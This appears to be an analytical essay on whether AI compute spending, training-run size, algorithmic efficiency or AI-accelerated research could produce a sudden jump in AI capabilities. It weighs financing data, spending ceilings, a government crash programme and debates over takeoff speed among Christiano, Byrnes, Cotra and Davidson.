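Anthropic's data centres are a clearer test of whether outsiders will pay for expected value. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since provided nearly that much debt, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. The largest part is $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which profits as customers install more of these chips, guarantees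 most of this debt, and a large group of lenders accepted 5.75% interest with that guarantee. Lenders without the guarantee required 8.5%, though they are also repaid after the others, and they provided only $4.5 billion, or 13% of the $34.5 billion.

So investors paid ahead of revenue, but suppliers with a stake in the project carried much of the risk. Those suppliers were still responding to expected value, since Broadcom can lose up to $29 billion if Anthropic fails. But their backing is weaker evidence that independent lenders foresaw the growth. Revenue has since caught up. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion and spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure.

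The third explanation is rivalry, which executives openly acknowledge. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said the risk of underinvesting is "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. A Dell'Oro analyst describes an investment race. Meta is the purest case, because it wants as much compute as anyone but has no large cloud business to rent it out.

Companies don't race for a technology they think is worthless, so rivalry also depends on expected value. But rivalry can exaggerate the response to that value, because each firm's spending then depends partly on what the others spend, and they could all cut back together. The motive matters for premise 2, because a race that happened to start in 2023 doesn't guarantee that investors respond to value in general, but it is irrelevant to premise 3 as long as the spending continues.

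Chip rental prices in 2026 suggest that customer demand now drives much of the spending. Rents rose even as compute tripled, when they should have fallen if companies were building data centres only to keep up with each other. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them grows three- to fourfold. They warn that the two figures are hard to compare directly. Some of the demand also comes from start-ups that pay with investors' money.

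The record since 2023 supports premise 2. Investment responded within about a year, then moved ahead of revenue based on expected returns. It is much harder to say how much of the rise would have happened without rivalry.

### How much more the industry could spend

The four firms are close to the limit of what they can pay for out of their own income. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that capital expenditure at the five largest firms was growing by 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing by 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. This projection was close to what happened. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they earned in that quarter, and Fitzgerald calculates that the four firms together had $62 billion left over for the past year, down from $209 billion the year before.

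Further growth at the old rate therefore needs money from lenders, new shareholders or a government. The table compares current spending with several ceilings. It uses 40% of US GDP for wartime spending, roughly the peak in the Second World War. The peak shares for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme come from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025).

| Ceiling | Amount per year ($ trillion) | Multiple of the four firms' AI spending ($0.55 trillion) | Multiple of the whole industry's ($1 trillion) |
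|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's share of US GDP (0.4%) | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Apollo programme's share of US GDP (0.8%) | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The four firms' operating cash flow in 2026 | 0.71 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Wartime share of US GDP (40%) | 12 | 22 | 12 |
| Investment that GATE recommends for 2025 | 25 | 45 | 25 |
| Gross world product | 100 | 180 | 100 |

Spending could not jump a thousandfold under any ceiling. Even a hundredfold jump would take all of gross world product, or more than half of it if current spending is measured more narrowly. A tenfold jump would require something like the wartime mobilization of the United States in 1944, which companies have no power to order. At short notice, companies could probably double or triple their spending at most, by borrowing heavily.

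AI spending has already reached the scale of war spending in absolute terms. Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, puts American spending in the costliest year of the Second World War at $1.15 trillion in 2025 dollars. The American economy is many times larger now, so a similar sum is a far smaller share of it.

AI spending had much more room to jump in 2023, when it was $55 billion, than it does now. A hundredfold jump was at least conceivable, since it would have cost $5.5 trillion, less than half of the wartime ceiling. A thousandfold jump was never realistic for the industry as a whole, because it would have cost more than half of gross world product.

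At 72% growth a year, spending takes almost 13 years to rise a thousandfold. Spending that starts at $1 trillion can't rise that far, because it would pass the wartime ceiling in less than five years and gross world product in eight and a half. If the firms had to fund their spending from cash flow, which grows 23% a year, a thousandfold rise would take 33 years.

### How much bigger one training run could be

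The largest training run costs a tiny fraction of all this. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the record cost of a training run in Epoch AI's data, which it tracks up to July 2026, has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. GPT-4 cost about $40 million, so the most expensive known run cost around $400 million. Companies now publish less about their models, so an unreported run may well have cost more.

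A tenfold rise in 40 months is a doubling every year, and at that pace a thousandfold rise takes ten years. But the four firms' AI spending has also risen tenfold since 2023, and the largest training run is still about 0.07% of it, as it was then. Davidson's model had this share climbing steeply once AI became useful enough, which hasn't happened so far. Developers have used their new chips to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of models it released.

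Dividing $1 trillion by $400 million gives a headroom of 2,500, but this is misleading evidence against premise 3 for training runs, because a run costs only a small part of the price of its hardware. GPT-4's hardware cost 20 times as much as the run, and 80,000 Hours projects a $6 billion run on a $60 billion cluster for 2028, a ratio of ten. A $400 million run therefore uses perhaps $4–8 billion of hardware. A run a thousand times larger would need $4–8 trillion, or four to eight years of the industry's current spending.

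The AI spending in the first table adds up to about $1.1 trillion since 2022. If that is a fair guide to the value of the hardware now in place, a single run on all of it could be about 140 to 275 times larger than the largest so far. (The total leaves out other owners of chips but includes the cost of buildings, and the two errors partly cancel.)

The next table divides this among possible owners. The shares for OpenAI and Google are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. The American share comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that about 75% of the computing performance in its data was in the United States.

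| Whose chips go into the run | Share of the world's AI compute | Size of the run, largest so far = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 10–15% | 14–40 |
| Google's | 25% | 35–70 |
| All in the United States | 75% | 100–210 |
| All in the world | 100% | 140–275 |

These figures are rough, but a different calculation using Epoch AI's compute shares gives a similar result. If OpenAI has about an eighth of the world's compute and its final training runs use at most a tenth of that, those runs use at most a little over 1% of the total, so the whole stock could support a run at least 80 times larger.

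Premise 3 is therefore strong for total spending but considerably weaker for the largest run. Google's row is the most important because its directors could make a run dozens of times larger without raising money or getting chips from anyone else. They would have to stop serving cloud customers, and Google's own products would suffer, so they would do it only if the result seemed worth more than several months of that business, as it might close to transformative AI.

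A jump of 35 to 70 times is between one and a half and two orders of magnitude. A single jump of this size could take one company across a substantial part of the four orders of magnitude that Davidson puts between partial and full automation, but the company could not make a thousandfold jump.

This kind of headroom may also grow. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and their compute was growing faster than the industry's. In an example from Epoch AI, their combined share starts at 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the world's, so they hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The more compute a single developer controls, the larger the run it can start on its own. Heavy early investment does not prevent this and may speed it up.

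There is less room for a further jump if developers put a larger share of their spending into their largest training run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has projected models that cost about $10 billion to train, 25 times the current record. 80,000 Hours expects runs of that scale to be possible by around 2028, but notes that growth in pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, has slowed because other ways of improving models worked better.

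### Chips, power and building time

Anyone who wants more compute than already exists has to wait for it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the industry ran short in 2025 of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit. Processors did not limit supply. Microsoft recently cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were late with the capacity it had ordered.

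Chip factories are likely to be the next limit. The share of TSMC's most advanced production that goes to AI chips can roughly double, and after that the number of AI chips can grow only as fast as TSMC adds capacity. New factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML might be able to support growth in chip production of only about 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by around 50% a year, whereas it tripled in 2025. Trillions of dollars of AI revenue might slowly loosen these limits.

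Power is harder to judge. If AI chips keep selling at the current rate, they will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would use 40%. On past trends, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading machine of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts. Berg and Ho cite an average of about five years to build a power station of more than three gigawatts. Data centres are faster to build. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would have been impressive for such a project.

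Sources disagree about whether money or hardware is scarcer. The Information names capital as the main bottleneck and mentions an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. Epoch AI draws the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's financing. Both could be right for different companies, since a small cloud provider can't offer lenders a guarantee from Broadcom. The distinction hardly matters for a last-minute rush, because a company that suddenly raised enough money would still be short of hardware.

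All of these limits apply to new compute. They do not stop a company, or a government, from moving chips that are already running.

### A government crash programme

Unlike a company, a government can spend without expecting a profit and can order rival companies to pool their chips. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a government AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project its first recommendation. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American national security state would become heavily involved in AI around 2026 or 2027.

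In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated what such a programme could achieve if the government combined the private sector's AI chips and invested $244 billion a year, the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme. They concluded that by the end of 2027 it could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 500 times as many as the largest run at the time and 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. That would be roughly two years ahead of the trend. The run would use the computing power of about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average. They thought the government could supply the power by giving the project priority access to power from gas plants already planned for 2027.

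Private investment has since grown to about four times the annual spending of the assumed Apollo-sized programme, so a programme of that size would add only about a quarter to what companies already spend. To raise total spending substantially, a government would have to go well beyond Apollo and towards a war economy, and the shortage of chips would limit what most of the extra money could buy.

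By pooling every AI chip in the United States, the government could start a run 100 to 210 times larger than any so far. If the stock of chips tripled again over the following year, as it did in 2025, the same share would support a run 300 to 630 times larger. A crash programme could therefore increase the largest run close to a thousandfold within a year or two, with hardly any rise in total spending. Berg and Ho's figure for pooling is much lower, a four- to fivefold increase, because they assume the project would still devote only the usual part of its compute to its largest run. The rest of the jump depends on officials being willing to halt nearly all other uses of the chips.

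Time is the main obstacle. A developer normally works up to a very large run through smaller ones, to find the faults that appear only at scale. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than expected. A project that skipped two orders of magnitude would have much more to find out. Lawsuits and resistance from the companies could add to the delay.

Applied to the military case, Christiano's argument implies that a rival should have started a smaller programme earlier, but governments don't respond to expected value as investors do. They might ignore AI for years and then react within weeks to a frightening demonstration or to news of a foreign project. Such a response would come late almost by definition, and early private investment would make it more powerful by filling the country with chips the government could take.

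The most likely trigger, a war over Taiwan, might also weaken the programme, because TSMC's factories would probably stop supplying new chips just as the government began to demand them. Officials would then be limited to the chips already in American data centres, which could still support a training run about a hundred times larger than any before it.

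## Whether capabilities can jump without a jump in spending

Even if all three premises are true, a developer could find a training method a thousand times more efficient and use it on chips it already owns. Effective compute would then jump by as much as if the developer's budget had risen a thousandfold.

### Byrnes's case for a cheap superintelligence

In 2025, Byrnes described the most extreme version of such a jump, in a scenario he calls "foom and doom". He expects superintelligence (AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain) to come from a different kind of AI that learns more like a brain, rather than from scaling language models. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, which a small group could find with little money and almost no warning.

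Byrnes thinks that once the new method does anything impressive that language models can't, it will need between zero and 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. He says the scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

In Byrnes's scenario, language models can earn and attract trillions, but the money goes into the wrong method. His objection goes further than Yudkowsky's similar 2021 objection about secrets. Yudkowsky worried that spending on the right method could multiply suddenly, whereas Byrnes describes a right method that hardly needs money, so it barely matters how much room spending has to grow.

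An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes concedes that technologies that could be extremely profitable rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 (whose thickest part is closer to where players hit the ball) and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

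The suitcase and the bat show that a whole industry can overlook a cheap idea, but the reward in both cases was small and few people were looking for improvements. Thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for ways to improve AI. The chain reaction is the only example of comparable importance, and although the idea itself was cheap, turning it into a weapon took the Manhattan Project. The examples therefore give more support to Byrnes's claim that people can miss a good idea than to his claim that exploiting it will be cheap.

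### What an early version would need

Critics of the scenario have a stronger reply, which doesn't assume that anyone has found the method yet. They argue that before anyone has a complete version, someone will have a worse one that lacks the most efficient tricks, and that it will first become useful on a very large cluster. One critic expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. This is Christiano's 2018 argument applied to another technology. The critic imagines a method that starts out a thousand times less compute-efficient than the human brain, and thinks that closing the gap would take a lot of research.

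Byrnes accepts that worse versions will exist, but he expects them to do nothing that language models don't already do, in which case nobody will pay for them. Another commenter objected that evolution proceeds by small steps, so each innovation in the brain must have been useful when it appeared. But AI researchers may not follow evolution's route. Inventors developed the steam engine through cruder engines that worked, but somebody who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that nothing moves until the last piece is in place.

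Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. His critic replies that, on this analogy, language models will do a substantial part of human work before the new method overtakes them, and that overtaking them will take a year or two and vast amounts of compute. From AlphaGo Zero's results, the critic estimates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

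That range doesn't rule out a jump in capabilities without a jump in spending. By the estimates in the previous section, Google's chips could support a training run 35 to 70 times larger than the largest so far, and all the AI chips in the world could support one 140 to 275 times larger. If a new method reached the level of a skilled human in a run matching the current record, its developers might cover much of the remaining distance with existing hardware. If it needed only a tenth of that compute, they would have ten times as much room to scale up. Byrnes's critic also concedes that scaling up could be fast if the data centres built for language models were still available. So investment in language models doesn't remove the overhang for a rival method, and may create one.

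Another objection is that learning about the world takes more resources than learning Go. A Go program can play itself millions of times and determine who won from the rules. An AI that has to run experiments might need resources that outsiders would notice. Byrnes answers that a superintelligence needn't know everything in advance if it can learn quickly. His example is an AI that starts with no knowledge of cryptocurrency and surpasses the leading experts after 24 hours of reading and trying out code. This is a good answer for subjects that people have already written about, but it is weaker for laboratory science, where Byrnes himself imagines an AI running hundreds of thousands of experiments at once.

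### The falling price of a given score

Even without a new kind of AI, progress that doesn't come from higher spending is already fast. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost falls a thousandfold in about 2.7 years.

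The rate at which prices fall varies a lot from case to case. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test. The cost fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a fall of more than 80-fold a year. For two mathematics tests, *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold.

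The 13-fold figure measures the price of using a model, so it shouldn't be treated as growth in algorithmic efficiency and added to the growth in spending. That price can fall for reasons that don't make training any cheaper. Chips improve, sellers accept lower margins, and small models learn from the answers of large ones, which somebody first had to pay to train. Developers also spend more on training to make models cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, note that frontier models are trained on up to a hundred times as much data for their size as would make the best use of training compute. This produces a smaller model that costs less per answer.

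Patel and Han also measured training efficiency directly, on a small scale. They trained models using combinations of public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take 11 years, compared with a little over six at the threefold annual rate that Epoch AI estimates.

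Their largest runs used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3, which probably biases the result. Patel and Han think many model improvements mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't detect. Better data may also help small models more than large ones.

The amount of compute needed to run an AI still matters for a sudden transition, because it affects how many copies can run on a given number of chips.

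### OpenAI's loss curve

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case from OpenAI's own code, after the first stage of training. The evaluation group METR analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

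Better algorithms need not explain most of this. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models nearly three years apart. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary research all at once and used the compute overhang that had built up. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, but thinks any other explanation has to beat it.

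If gw is right, this is a small example of the kind of jump that the spending argument doesn't rule out. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If pretraining runs stayed the same size for two years of that growth, they could then grow ninefold just by returning to their old share of the budget. Investors had responded early and paid for the chips, but their spending didn't make pretraining progress smooth.

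The size of the jump is also uncertain. OpenAI had little held-out text to test on, and a change in how its models divide text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. So there was progress during the flat part of the curve. The steep part also has no clear counterpart in the broader capability indices. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs (Techkoll 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet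 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*).

### Faster research at Anthropic

METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the method, and is 1.4-fold when METR includes other companies' models.

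METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The report adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

If the estimate is right, software must have sped up by more than a factor of two, because training compute kept growing at about its old rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts it at 2.5 to 3 times. This follows from the identity for effective compute. If *c* is the share of the original growth (in logarithms) that came from training compute, then

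necessary speed-up in software = (2 − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

which gives 2.5 if compute supplied a third of the growth and 3 if it supplied half.

Cotra then estimates how much more research labour it would take to speed up software progress two- to threefold. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour, so the speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

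Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this gives AI too much credit. When AI makes researchers faster, they can test more ideas, so the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different thing. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

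and concludes that the growth of R&D compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to under 50%. To see why it matters, suppose that Anthropic has twice as much R&D compute as its old trend would have given it. This alone makes software progress 37% faster, and the increase in labour needed for a 2.5-fold speed-up falls from about fivefold to threefold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total compute spending grows fourfold a year, so the objection is plausible. It would also mean that some of the progress that seems to come from software depends on money after all.

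A late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) suggests a different cause, the introduction of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced these models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of the four measures it examined. On this account, AI assistance explains less of the change, but a new training method roughly doubled the pace of progress at two companies without a comparable jump in spending.

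Even a twofold speed-up is early compared with recent forecasts. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8%.

### Whether compute would hold software back

If AI takes over most AI research, software might improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The main objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so at some point extra researchers are no use without extra chips. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson examined this objection with a formula that economists use for production:

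Y = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is cognitive labour, all equal to 1 today. The substitution parameter ρ determines how well labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, Y can't exceed K × 2^(−1/ρ), no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they are. With ρ = −0.2 and today's compute, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace.

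The table shows the pace of progress that the formula gives for different amounts of labour.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |

Epoch AI had argued for about −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing, and concluded that a software explosion would fizzle out after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Davidson's main replies are these:

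- Economists estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold. A software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude.
- Their estimates cover more workers, but not workers who become cleverer or think faster.
- Over longer periods ρ comes out closer to zero, because firms reorganise production around whatever is abundant. AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.
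- Better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

The last reply is strong only if small experiments are informative. A sceptic can say that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, and that such experiments get no cheaper. Davidson answers that over the past ten years training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so developers had enough compute for fewer experiments of that size, but algorithms kept improving.

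Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because it seems implausible that software progress is capped at less than ten times its current pace. This is a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers, and the evidence from Anthropic isn't yet enough to test it. If Cotra is right that AI has multiplied labour about tenfold, every value of ρ from −0.4 to 0 gives a speed-up between 2.4 and 3.2, and nobody can measure software progress precisely enough to tell these apart. The differences would become measurable only with much more labour, and by then the explosion may be well under way.

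Even Epoch AI's value would allow rapid change for a while. At six times the current pace, algorithms that now improve threefold a year would improve about 700-fold a year, though this would require unlimited labour and diminishing returns would then slow progress. Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Such a gain would be at least a hundred times larger than the thousandfold jump in spending that the original argument is meant to rule out.

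The ceiling is also proportional to K. A world that has ten times as many chips because it invested early can reach ten times the pace before compute limits it. Early investment that prevents a jump in spending therefore allows a larger jump in software.

### Where the disputants stand

Cotra, who took part in the 2021 debate, calls METR's findings about Anthropic the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In some ways this is the path Christiano expected, in which heavy investment comes first and AI speeds up human researchers before it can replace them. But a year is too short for world output to complete a four-year doubling, so on that extrapolation takeoff would be fast by his definition.

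Byrnes still defends the scenario of a sudden leap in capabilities, and complains that many researchers treat it as extremely unlikely or already refuted. The success of language models can't refute it, because he doesn't expect superintelligence to come from them. His main critic expects a transition of six months to a few years, possibly a decade, and says that this forecast doesn't depend much on language models either.

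In response to OpenAI's loss curve, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it. This is a problem for the premise that investors respond early to value, because they can watch the loss fall year after year and still not know what the next model will be able to do or what it will be worth.
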